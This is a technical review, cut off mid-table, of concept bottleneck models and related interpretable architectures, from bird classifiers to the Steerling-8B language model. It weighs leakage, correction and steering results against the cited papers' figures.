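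In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species labels with the original labels for each photograph and found that they agreed on only about 82 percent of image–concept pairs. The bird units' 97 percent concept accuracy is therefore partly a warning sign, because a model that reported only what was visible would score much lower. Corrections on this benchmark are also easier than in practice, because each true value entered comes from the species' list of attributes.

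The best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues tried identified only 37.5 percent of the species from the true concept labels for each photograph, while their joint bottleneck model reached 72.6 percent. The lower figure isn't a strict ceiling, because a single crowd worker labelled each photograph and graded scores can carry real visual detail that a yes or no loses. But the gap of about 35 percentage points is a lot of accuracy to attribute to the named concepts.

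To find out where the extra accuracy came from, they restricted how much of the image each concept score could depend on. A linear classifier recovered the species from the scores 72 percent of the time when the encoder saw the whole bird, 43 percent when it saw patches 33 pixels wide, and 16 percent when it saw patches 9 pixels wide. The smaller patches also made the concepts harder to recognise, so not all of the drop is due to reduced leakage. Adding the task loss to the 33-pixel model increased species accuracy from 43 to 55 percent and reduced concept accuracy from 90 to 71 percent.

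Even the local model's scores often peaked in the wrong part of the image. When it was trained on species labels, its scores for head concepts peaked near the head 80 percent of the time, but its scores for body concepts peaked near the body only 18 percent of the time. The head identifies the species well, so the model used it to predict concepts about the rest of the bird. Training on labels for each photograph changed the figures to 59 percent for head concepts and 46 percent for body concepts. A unit on its assigned axis can agree with its label and still respond to something else, so the quality of the labels matters as much as the architecture.

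### Repairs and what they give up

The simplest repair is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the output layer. In the spur example, 0.60 and 0.85 both become 1, and the information about swelling disappears. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero in models with independent training and hard concepts. But rounding also removes any legitimate information the concepts leave out, and many units together can still identify an input. After Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of the joint bird model, a linear classifier still recovered the species 68 percent of the time.

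Another repair adds a side channel of unlabelled units to carry information that the named concepts leave out. Koh and colleagues foresaw that the side channel may also carry the concept someone is trying to correct. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) later reported that corrections had little effect on the accuracy of such hybrid models. The extra units also don't reliably learn a missing concept. When Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit to their model with two of three concepts, it matched the third in some runs but not in others.

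The 2022 paper introduced concept embedding models, which replace each concept's single unit with a vector. For each concept, the encoder uses the input to produce a vector c⁺ for "present" and a vector c⁻ for "absent", and estimates the probability p that the concept is present. The output layer receives p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻. Correcting the concept to "present" sets p to 1, so the output layer receives only c⁺ for that concept. During training, the model randomly replaces some of its predictions with the true values so that it learns to respond to corrections.

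These models hold their accuracy when labels are scarce. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, compared them on the birds with all 112 concepts and with a random quarter of them:

| Model | Species accuracy, all concepts | Species accuracy, a quarter of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain joint bottleneck | 71.0% | 56.5% |
| Hybrid with a side channel | 73.7% | 72.1% |
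| Concept embeddings | 76.7% | 74.4% |
| Standard network | 71.2% | 71.4% |

But the concept no longer lies on one axis, and the vectors encode much more than the concept. When Saralajew and colleagues trained an embedding model on labels for each photograph, it identified the species 67.5 percent of the time. A linear classifier was right only 52.2 percent of the time using the model's visible concept scores, but 68.6 percent using the vectors behind them. In a version trained on species labels, blurring the body part that a concept describes changed the predicted species 19 percent of the time. It lowered the concept's score by just 0.034 on a scale of 0 to 1, so someone monitoring the scores would have missed most of what changed the prediction.

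Embedding models often respond well to corrections, but their output layers may still make little use of the concepts themselves. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, the vector for a concept's true state carried more information about the answer than the vector for its false state. Correcting the concept then selects the more informative vector, which can raise accuracy by itself.

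The last repair removes the need for human labels. A language model proposes concepts for the task, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each image matches each concept. This makes large concept sets easy to label, but nobody has checked that each score measures the concept it is named after. Parisini and colleagues point out that these models train in sequence on soft scores, so they should leak as other sequential models do. The method also depends on a general-purpose model that works well on the subject, which may not exist for a specialised medical task.

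### Is some leakage worth keeping?

If the labelled concepts don't determine the answer, a model that uses only those concepts must be inaccurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore argues for "benign" leakage, in which the model keeps the information that the concepts lack but holds its information about each concept in a known component that a correction can replace.

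To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the task error when every concept has its true value and the leaked information is still present. The output layer then learns to use the true concepts where it can and the side channel for the rest. In a test, a hybrid bird model with 22 concept units and 500 unlabelled ones reached 73.3 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained bottleneck, and responded well to corrections. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well.

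Espinosa Zarlenga also looked at which units mattered most for each species. On average, 4.3 of the hybrid's five largest weights belonged to the same concepts as the independent model's. Two independent models with different random seeds shared 4.5, while a hybrid without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

This is good evidence that a side channel needn't make the named units useless, and it weakens the case for removing all leakage. The hybrid works for someone who wants to correct a known concept, but not for someone who wants to know everything behind a decision, because 500 of its units have no names and the large gain in accuracy shows that they contribute a lot.

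### Corrections when the data change

Models make more mistakes on inputs unlike their training data, so people are most likely to need to correct them there. Bottlenecks can help on such inputs even when nobody intervenes. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then changed which background went with which species for testing. The standard network misidentified the species in 62.7 percent of test images, compared with 48 to 50 percent for the bottleneck models. Several species share each attribute, so attributes are less tied to any one background than species are.

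Leakage can undo this advantage, an effect Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. They added speckled noise to test images and then corrected the concepts. Once all the concepts had their true values, a plain bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because each correction sets a unit to a fixed value that the noise can't affect. Concept embeddings remained much less accurate on the noisy images. A correction selects one of two vectors, but the encoder computes both from the image, so the noise still reaches the output layer. The same happens with side channels.

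Their remedy, MixCEM, builds each vector from a fixed part, the same for every input, and a part computed from the image. It multiplies the image part by 1 minus the uncertainty of the concept prediction. When the predicted probability is 0.5, the uncertainty is 1 and the image part vanishes. When the prediction is confident, nearly all of the image part remains. Noisy images tend to make predictions uncertain, so the model relies more on the fixed part. With a quarter of the bird concepts, MixCEM matched the accuracy of ordinary embeddings on clean images, at 74.5 percent, and gained much more from corrections on noisy ones. It didn't always recover its full accuracy, and it can't help if the image is so degraded that the expert can't identify the concept either.

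Even when the image is ordinary, a correction can also give the output layer unusual inputs, because a layer trained on predicted scores may never have received exact true values. *V-CEM* (2025) reports slight drops in accuracy after corrections to plain bottlenecks on two datasets without added noise. *TRACE* (2026), a model that assesses how brain tumours respond to treatment, addresses this by randomly mixing true and predicted concepts during training. It also penalises disagreement between the answers with and without corrections. Of the components tested, this contributed most to performance.

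Switching a concept off is a harsher test. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) trained models to recognise objects such as beds in photographs that also contained cats, then tested them on photographs that contained dogs instead. When the misleading concepts were set to zero, a linear bottleneck's accuracy fell sharply, while a model that passed the concepts through nonlinear functions before adding the results kept 82 percent accuracy on the beds. Even when every concept has its own unit, whether one can be removed safely depends on how the output layer has learned to combine them.

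## Language models with a built-in concept layer

An image classifier with a concept bottleneck chooses from a short list of answers, such as 200 bird species, while a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step. No list of named concepts determines which token comes next. For example, the concepts "formal" and "about sport" don't determine whether the next word should be a verb. A language model that writes text therefore needs a second route for everything its concept layer leaves out. As with the side channels in image models, this route may also carry the named concepts, in which case editing their units changes little.

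### From classifying text to writing it

Early concept models for text only classified it. In Text Bottleneck Models, as described in *Concept Layers* (2025), GPT-4 defined the concepts and labelled the texts, and a linear layer predicted the category from the labels. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculated that labelling one dataset of 560,000 texts with 476 concepts in this way would take about 267 million queries. They instead used a sentence-embedding model to turn the text and the concept's name into vectors, and used the dot product of the vectors as the label.

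With these labels, their classifiers were 1 to 5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuned models. ChatGPT had suggested a separate list of concepts for each category, and they closed most of the gap by setting a concept's label to zero whenever the text belonged to a different category. The corrected labels therefore contain information about the category the classifier is supposed to predict. If "overpriced" is on the list for negative reviews, its label is zero for every positive review, including one that complains about the prices. The species-wide labels in the bird benchmark have the same flaw.

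Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" unit in a classifier of Yelp reviews, and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model judged that 79 percent of these reviews described something as overpriced. Unless that model missed many complaints about price, the unit was responding to something else in the other 21 percent.

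Sun and colleagues added a concept layer to Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to generate text. The model's final hidden vector feeds a set of concept units and a set of unnamed units, and one linear layer computes the score of every possible next token from both sets. To keep concepts out of the unnamed units, they trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from those units, while training the units to make the classifier give every concept equal probability. To test whether the concept units controlled the output, they set one concept's unit to 100 and the other concept units to 0, generated 100 tokens, and used another classifier to check whether the text had the intended topic or sentiment.

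| Dataset | Concepts | Success, with adversarial training | Success, without it | Perplexity, concept model | Perplexity, ordinary fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 82% | 57% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| AG News | 4 | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the generated text is under the original Llama 3 8B, so lower values suggest more fluent text. It nearly doubled on Yelp, though Sun and colleagues consider the differences unimportant because broken text scores around 500. Adversarial training produced a large gain on every dataset, which is good evidence that a concept unit controls the output only if training keeps its concept out of the other route. Still, no dataset had more than 14 concepts, and each text had exactly one.

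*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses up to 718 concepts in protein sequence models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters. The design builds on concept bottleneck generative models, which pair the known concepts with an unlabelled "unknown" channel. The model predicts a value for each concept, multiplies it by a vector learned for that concept and concatenates the resulting vectors, so each concept has its own block of coordinates. An orthogonality loss reduces the cosine similarity between the known and unknown parts. Ismail and colleagues note that this encourages separation but does not guarantee it.

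They tested control by masking 5 percent of a protein's sequence and having the model fill it in to raise or lower one of 14 properties, such as how strongly the protein repels water. The targeted properties changed about three times as much as in models that receive the desired value as an input tag. A formula computes each property from the sequence, so this result doesn't depend on a judge model's scores. The effect on prediction quality is less clear. At 150 million parameters, the concept model had a perplexity of 3.20 on antibody sequences, compared with 2.62 and 2.74 for two tagged models trained on the same data, but the tagged models also received the true values of some properties.

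Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, count models with a side channel as interpretable by design, but say that these models gain capability by letting their explanations match their computation less closely. Steerling-8B makes the same tradeoff with far more concepts.

### How Steerling-8B splits its hidden state

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B and describes it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The company develops the approach and serves the model through its own product. Two of the authors also worked on the protein models. All the results for Steerling-8B below come from Guide Labs.

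Most language models predict one token after another, but Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. It works through a text in blocks of 64 tokens. Its 32 transformer layers are otherwise fairly ordinary. The concept module comes after the last layer, just before the matrix that turns the hidden vector, h, into a logit (a score) for each token in the vocabulary.

One small network reads h and gives each of 33,732 known concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Another does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels and take shape during training. Every concept also has an embedding, a learned vector as long as h. The module multiplies each embedding by its concept's activation and adds up the results, giving k̂ for the known concepts and û for the unknown ones. A residual, ε, holds whatever is left:

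h = k̂ + û + ε

The next step is linear, so the logit of a token splits in the same way. Take a hidden vector with only two units, h = (1.8, 1.0), and suppose that the token "oven" has the output weights (2, 1). Its logit is 2 × 1.8 + 1 × 1.0 = 4.6. With two known concepts and one unknown concept, the split might be:

| Part | Activation | Embedding | Contribution to h | Contribution to the logit of "oven" |
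|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: cooking | 0.9 | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) | 2.7 |
| Known: law | 0.2 | (1, −1) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.2 |
| Unknown concept 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.2 |
| Residual | – | – | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| Total | | | (1.8, 1.0) | 4.6 |

Setting the cooking activation to 0 lowers the logit by exactly 2.7, provided the other parts keep their values. (If the module recalculated the residual afterwards, the residual would absorb the change and the logit would stay at 4.6.)

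The parts add up exactly because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. They would do so even if the embeddings were random or the concepts' names were shuffled. The arithmetic guarantees that each number is a real part of the logit, but experiments are needed to show whether the part called "cooking" has to do with cooking and whether the concepts make up much of the total.

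The module gives each concept its own axis in the list of activations, but not in the hidden vector, which is the final state of the residual stream. A monitor can read the activation for cooking as a single number. In the hidden vector, cooking is a learned direction, and the units' own axes have no assigned meaning. In a two-unit example where that direction is (1, 1), moving along it changes both units.

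The model has 134,928 concept embeddings in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles, and adding some of one concept to the hidden vector generally adds a little of others. Guide Labs writes that the module "sidesteps superposition by construction", but this is true only in the sense that nobody has to search for the directions. The protein models avoided the overlap by placing their concepts side by side. Doing the same here would take a separate weight from every concept to each of the 100,281 vocabulary tokens, or about 13.5 billion weights, which is more than the whole model has.

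### Labels and losses

Steerling-8B needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens, and no suitable set existed. Guide Labs had a language model write free-form tags for 44 million passages, then clustered and merged the 14 million distinct tags into about 33,600 concepts. Short lists of tones, demographic references and alignment-related categories brought the total to 33,732. A smaller model trained on these labels then annotated about 11 billion passages.

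The concept names are better than the labels on individual passages. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people saw the words most characteristic of a concept and rated from 1 to 5 how well candidate names fitted them. The generated names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. A language model rated how well the annotator's labels fitted individual passages and gave an average of 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present".

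Training combines the usual language-modelling loss with three others. One of these, the concept loss, uses labels that apply to a whole passage of roughly 150 to 256 tokens and don't show where the concept occurs. The model therefore computes the probability that the concept appears at least once. If a passage has three masked tokens with cooking activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78. The loss is small if the passage is labelled "cooking" and large if it isn't.

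The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to account for whatever the labels leave out. In the example above, suppose the labels are "yes" for cooking and "no" for law. These labels contribute (1, 1), so the unknown part should be (1.8, 1.0) − (1, 1) = (0.8, 0). It is actually (0.5, 0.2), which gives a squared error of 0.13. Reducing this error also tends to shrink the residual.

The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones. It is a scaled sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of the known part k̂ and every coordinate of the unknown part û, computed over a batch of tokens. It is zero if no coordinate of û is linearly correlated with any coordinate of k̂. It can't detect nonlinear dependence, and because it uses covariance instead of correlation, it grows when the vectors get longer.

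The language-modelling loss could still cause the known activations to leak. To limit this, training replaces the predicted activations with the true labels, always at the start and half the time later in pretraining. Guide Labs tested this schedule on models with about 1.5 billion parameters. Reducing the share of true labels to zero left capability unchanged, but the embeddings matched their concepts' names less well, with scores levelling off near 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of reaching about 3.7.

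They also tried removing the residual, which made the module a strict bottleneck. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, levelled off at about 31 percent instead of 36, and the validation loss was much worse throughout. They kept the residual but randomly dropped it during training so that the model would rely on it less.

### What the layer costs

To measure how the module affects loss, Guide Labs trained families of smaller models with and without it. Some families were diffusion models and others were autoregressive models, which predict one token after another. For each of several fixed compute budgets, Guide Labs trained models of different sizes, giving larger models fewer tokens, and estimated the lowest loss achievable with that budget. The two families in each pair used the same data and optimizer settings, so these are the fairest comparisons available.

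If C is the compute budget, the lowest loss fell roughly in proportion to a power of C:

| Backbone | Exponent without the module | Exponent with the module |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Guide Labs points to a bias in the experiment that makes models with the module seem to improve faster than they do. The concept library was the same size in every model, so the module made up about 89 percent of all parameters in the model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, compared with about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The smallest concept models were therefore unusually weak for their size. Taken literally, the result means that models with the module improve faster than the others and would eventually overtake them, but Guide Labs doesn't claim that.

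*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* concludes that the module imposes a small offset that stays fixed as models scale. The results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because the same bias could hide slow growth. The sweeps also cover a narrow range of compute. The paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude, but the budgets it lists differ by a factor of 17 for the ordinary models and 31 for the concept models. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest concept budget.

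A curve fitted to the small concept models predicted a validation loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 2.72. A simpler straight-line fit on logarithmic scales predicted about 2.25. The curve's accuracy suggests that developers can use small concept models to plan a large one, but it doesn't show how well an ordinary model would have done with the same training.

Only a matched 8B model without the concept module could show that, and Guide Labs reports none. Instead, they compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size from other developers, before instruction tuning:

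| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | ARC-C | HellaSwag | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 8.0 | 46.4 | 52.3 | 70.3 | 75.9 | 64.2 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 45.9 | 46.3 | 76.0 | 79.1 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 6.0 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 75.4 | 79.2 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 24.3 | 64.3 | 53.2 | 81.2 | 81.2 | 72.3 |
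| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 31.4 | 65.9 | 45.9 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 74.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 65.4 | 53.1 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 77.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 19.1 | 63.7 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 80.1 | 77.2 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute, and Steerling-8B's average is about 11 percent below theirs. It averages higher than LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without that test, it averages 52.9, compared with 54.0 for LLaMA 2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Guide Labs added mathematical text late in training because the model was weak at mathematics, so the advantage probably comes from the data. Because the models differ in data, compute and architecture, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the concept module.

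After instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, the gap between Steerling-8B and the stronger models is wider. On a somewhat different set of six tests, Steerling-8B averages 33.6, compared with 51.7 for OLMo 2, 54.7 for LLaDA and 55.4 for LLaMA 3. LLaDA is the most similar to Steerling-8B, since it is also a diffusion model of the same size.

### Do the concepts improve with scale?

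Guide Labs measured the concept module in four ways. The first two are the concept loss and the independence loss on held-out text. The third, concept contribution, is the share of a logit that comes from concepts instead of the residual. In the example with "oven", the known concepts supply 2.9 and the unknown one 1.2, so the share is 4.1 out of 4.6, or 0.89. For the fourth, known concept alignment, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the concept's name matches the tokens whose logits its embedding raises most.

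All four measures improved with compute in both families of concept models. Guide Labs fitted curves to the small models' results, using either total compute alone or the numbers of parameters and training tokens separately. They then compared the curves' predictions with the results for Steerling-8B after its second stage of training. R² is the share of the variation between the small models that a curve explains.

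| Metric | R², compute alone | Prediction | R², parameters and tokens | Prediction | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.002 | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 0.75 | 2.157 | 0.94 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.915 | 0.88 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 0.64 | 3.870 | 0.93 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

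Compute alone explains the small models' results only moderately well. Guide Labs emphasises that Steerling-8B's independence loss was better than the compute-only prediction of 2.157. But the loss was about two and a half times the 0.624 predicted by the other curve, which fits the small models much better. Steerling-8B did worse on alignment than both curves predicted.

The improvement may also be partly due to the fixed library being too big for the small models. All the concept models had the same number of concepts to represent, but the backbones listed for the sweeps range from 320 to 3,840 units wide, and wider models have more room to keep embeddings apart. A test in which the library grew with the model could separate the two explanations.

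The concept loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. On held-out text, the annotator assigned about eight concepts to each passage. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0023, which also rounds to 0.002. The reported loss is therefore little evidence of how well the units detect their concepts. Alignment is more informative because pretraining never directly rewards it. A score of 3.77 means that most of the tokens a typical concept promotes are related to its name, with some noise.

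Concept contribution also needs careful reading because it includes the unknown concepts. In the "oven" example the share is 0.89, but the known concepts supply only 0.63. The metric also sums absolute values, so contributions that cancel each other out still increase it. If the known concepts added 5 to a logit, the unknown ones subtracted 4 and the residual added 0.5, the metric would be 0.95, even though the residual would make up a third of the final logit of 1.5.

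None of the four measures detects leakage. The independence loss can show whether unknown concepts duplicate known ones, but a "sport" unit that also encodes gender could score well on every measure.

### What each stage of training changed

Steerling-8B went through pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens, a further 150 billion tokens known as mid-training, and instruction tuning. The module's figures at the end of each stage were:

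| Stage | Concept loss | Independence loss | Concept contribution | Known concept alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.002 | 1.907 | 0.851 | 3.730 |
| Mid-training | 0.002 | 1.546 | 0.876 | 3.770 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.002 | 2.863 | 0.893 | 3.810 |

The independence loss was low for most of pretraining and rose sharply in the last third. By then the training schedule was masking most of the input tokens, and the model relied more on its own concept predictions and less on true labels. Guide Labs thinks these changes together caused the rise, which had not appeared in its smaller tests.

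Mid-training returned to a balanced mix of masking levels and added a second independence term, which separates the residual from the known concepts. It also limited the model to its 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts for each token, which makes explanations much shorter. The independence loss fell by 19 percent, but the limit may have contributed to this drop. In the scaling runs, a final phase with the same limit and other changes reduced the loss by a factor of 3 to 10.

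During instruction tuning, the loss rose by 85 percent, from 1.546 to 2.863. The paper calls this a decrease, but says it indicates more overlap between known and unknown concepts. Only a rise would indicate that, so "decrease" must be a mistake. Guide Labs suggests that an assistant's answers may differ in concepts from the surrounding conversation more than neighbouring passages of a web page differ from each other, which would make concepts harder to predict.

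Concept contribution rose from 0.876 to 0.893 during the same stage, which Guide Labs presents as an improvement. The rise may be related to the greater overlap. Both figures would increase if the known and unknown vectors grew longer, or if the known and unknown concepts partly cancelled each other out. The published numbers aren't enough to tell whether either happened. More overlap makes the named concepts less useful for control, because the unknown concepts may still carry something that an operator has removed from the known ones.

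### Steering with the concepts' own directions

Sun and colleagues steered their model by setting the value of a concept's unit, which is a single coordinate. Guide Labs instead steers along the concept's learned direction, adding a multiple of its embedding to the hidden vectors at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards. It adjusts the multiple for each concept so that the largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same for all concepts.

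They tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model wrote 128 tokens from a fixed prompt, and a language model gave the text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. They combined the two average ratings using the harmonic mean, which is high only when both averages are high. For comparison, they also tried putting the concept's name and description in the prompt instead of steering.

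| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

In the pretrained model, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse. For about a third of the concepts, the activation stayed near zero however strongly Guide Labs steered. This is possible because a concept has two separate sets of learned weights. A small network computes the concept's activation from certain patterns in the hidden vector, and the embedding adds another pattern to that vector. Nothing in pretraining required the small network to respond to the concept's own embedding when it was added from outside.

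Mid-training therefore included four short phases, each on about 400 million tokens with token-level labels. During these phases, Guide Labs added a concept's embedding at the tokens that expressed it and used two extra losses. One rewarded the model for activating the concept's unit, and the other for predicting words characteristic of the concept. After these phases, the embedding activated its concept in a single step.

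In a separate comparison of shorter runs, the model scored 1.189 with this practice and 1.088 without it, and its scores on general tests barely changed. The practice therefore works, but it doesn't explain all of the gain in the final model, because even the run without it improved on the pretrained model's 1.020.

After full mid-training, steering scored 1.148, still slightly below the 1.156 that prompting scored in the pretrained model. Guide Labs doesn't report a prompting score for the mid-trained model, which was more capable overall and might have responded better to prompts too. They also don't report steering scores after instruction tuning, which left out the two steering losses. The overlap between known and unknown concepts grew during that stage.

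The test covers only adding a concept. To suppress one, Guide Labs now subtracts its embedding from the hidden vectors and lowers the logits of only the tokens that the embedding promotes. Subtracting the concept's whole contribution from the logits also raises every token that the embedding had pushed down. When they did this with "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The current method prevents this, but the unknown concepts and the residual may still carry information about publishing.

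## Rotations and penalties that move concepts onto chosen axes

Steerling-8B gives each concept its own unit in an added module, but training determines the concept's direction in the residual stream. A designer can instead keep the network's existing layers and control which directions represent concepts in one of them. The output then doesn't have to be computed entirely from named concepts, so the labels need to cover only a few concepts and a small share of the data.

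Concept whitening rotates a layer until labelled examples point along their assigned axes. Sparse Concept Anchoring adds penalties to the training loss to pull a few labelled examples towards a chosen axis. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* fixes every axis of a small language model's residual stream in advance but does not name them.

### Whitening a layer and then rotating it

Chen and colleagues designed concept whitening in 2020 to replace a batch normalisation layer, a standard component of image networks that gives each unit a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Batch normalisation leaves units correlated, which can make unrelated concepts look alike. Suppose two units have a correlation of 0.8, and their average activations are (2, 1) for images of aeroplanes and (1, 2) for images of beds. The cosine of the angle between these averages is 0.8, largely because the data are stretched along the diagonal.

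Whitening removes the stretch. It subtracts the mean μ from each activation vector z and multiplies the result by a matrix W:

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, W divides the part of each vector along (1, 1) by √1.8 and the part along (1, −1) by √0.2. The aeroplane average moves to (2.24, 0) and the bed average to (0, 2.24), so the two are now at right angles. They also land on the axes, but only because of the numbers in this example. Whitened concepts usually point in other directions, so the next step rotates them onto the axes.

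Because a whitened layer stays white under any rotation, there is a free choice of rotation matrix Q. Concept whitening looks for the Q that solves

maximise Σⱼ (average of qⱼᵀψ(z) over the examples of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I

where qⱼ, the j-th column of Q, is the axis assigned to concept j. Suppose the whitened averages of two concepts are (1.2, 1.6) and (−1.6, 1.2). On the original axes, the sum is 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4. With q₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and q₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), each concept scores 2 on its own axis and 0 on the other, and the sum rises to 4. The constraint keeps the axes perpendicular and of length 1. Without it, the sum could grow forever just by making the axes longer.

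Training alternates between two kinds of update:

1. On ordinary batches, the task loss updates the network's weights while Q stays fixed. Running averages update W and μ.
2. After every 20 batches, labelled concept examples go through the network, and only Q changes.

The second update is

Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, with A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

where η is the step size and G is the gradient with respect to Q of minus the sum above. The transpose of A is −A, which makes everything in front of Q an exact rotation. Q therefore remains orthogonal after every step and needs no correction.

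The concept labels directly train only Q, not the weights that compute the activations, so they can't create a distinction that the layer doesn't already make.

### What whitening achieved

Chen and colleagues took four networks already trained to recognise scenes such as bedrooms and airfields, replaced one normalisation layer in each, and trained them for one more pass through the data. The concepts were objects such as "person" and "airplane". The example images for each concept were cropped from a different set of photographs, so the scene images didn't need object labels.

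Accuracy hardly changed. The largest drop was from 54.5 to 53.9 percent, in an 18-layer network, and the two deepest networks gained 0.2 percentage points each. The extra pass through the data could have offset a small loss in accuracy.

To measure how well the concepts separated, they trained one network with seven concepts and divided the similarity between different concepts by the similarity within each. This ratio averaged 0.94 in the standard network and 0.35 after whitening. A standard network trained with an extra loss for classifying the seven concepts, using one unit for each, still had a ratio of 0.85, so training units on labels does not by itself make concepts perpendicular.

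Whitening probably accounts for much of this separation, regardless of the rotation. Purity is a better test of the rotation because it measures how well the value on a concept's axis distinguishes images of that concept from images of others. Chen and colleagues calculated it as an AUC for each of 14 concepts, using held-out images and 79 other concepts for comparison. The whitened axes generally scored higher than the best single unit of a standard network and higher than concept directions fitted after training. The study did not include a whitening and rotation fitted afterwards to an unchanged network, which would have shown how much the training itself contributed.

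In the second layer of the network, the images that scored highest on the "airplane" axis were mostly white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on that axis than on the "bed" axis. In the sixteenth layer, the top images all showed the right object, and the blue bed ranked high on "bed". The early layer had no direction for airplanes, so the rotation aligned the axis with the closest available direction. The designer still has to check whether an axis responds to the concept it is named after.

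Shuffling one axis's values between images and measuring how much the loss grows tests whether the network uses that axis. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made airfields much harder to recognise but had almost no effect on bedrooms.

Whitening forces units to be uncorrelated, so they cannot perfectly match concepts that tend to occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky". If two concepts have a correlation of 0.8 and two uncorrelated units match them equally well, each unit can have a correlation of at most 0.89 with its own concept. At that limit, it still has a correlation of 0.45 with the other concept. Chen and colleagues suggest whitening groups of units instead, so that units in the same group could stay correlated. Even uncorrelated units can share information in nonlinear ways, which is consistent with the leakage that Mahinpei and colleagues found in whitened models.

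### Pulling a few examples towards an axis

Sparse Concept Anchoring changes the network's weights as well as its orientation. Fraser and Wielopolski tested it on small autoencoders that take a colour as three numbers (red, green and blue), encode it in four or five units and reconstruct it. The middle layer divides its activation vector z by its length, giving ẑ = z/‖z‖, so every colour becomes a point on a sphere and only the vector's direction carries information.

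The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a separation term and one or more concept terms, each with its own weight. The separation term is the average of

(ẑᵢ · ẑⱼ)¹⁰⁰

over all pairs of examples in a batch. The large exponent means that it acts only on near-duplicates. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, while a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes less than 0.0001. This spreads the colours over the sphere without pushing related colours far apart.

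The concept terms decide where particular concepts go. In this table, v = (1, 0, 0, 0) is the direction assigned to red, and the last two columns show each penalty for two sample vectors:

| Term | Penalty | Applies to | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − ẑ·v | Labelled examples | 0.4 | 1.6 |
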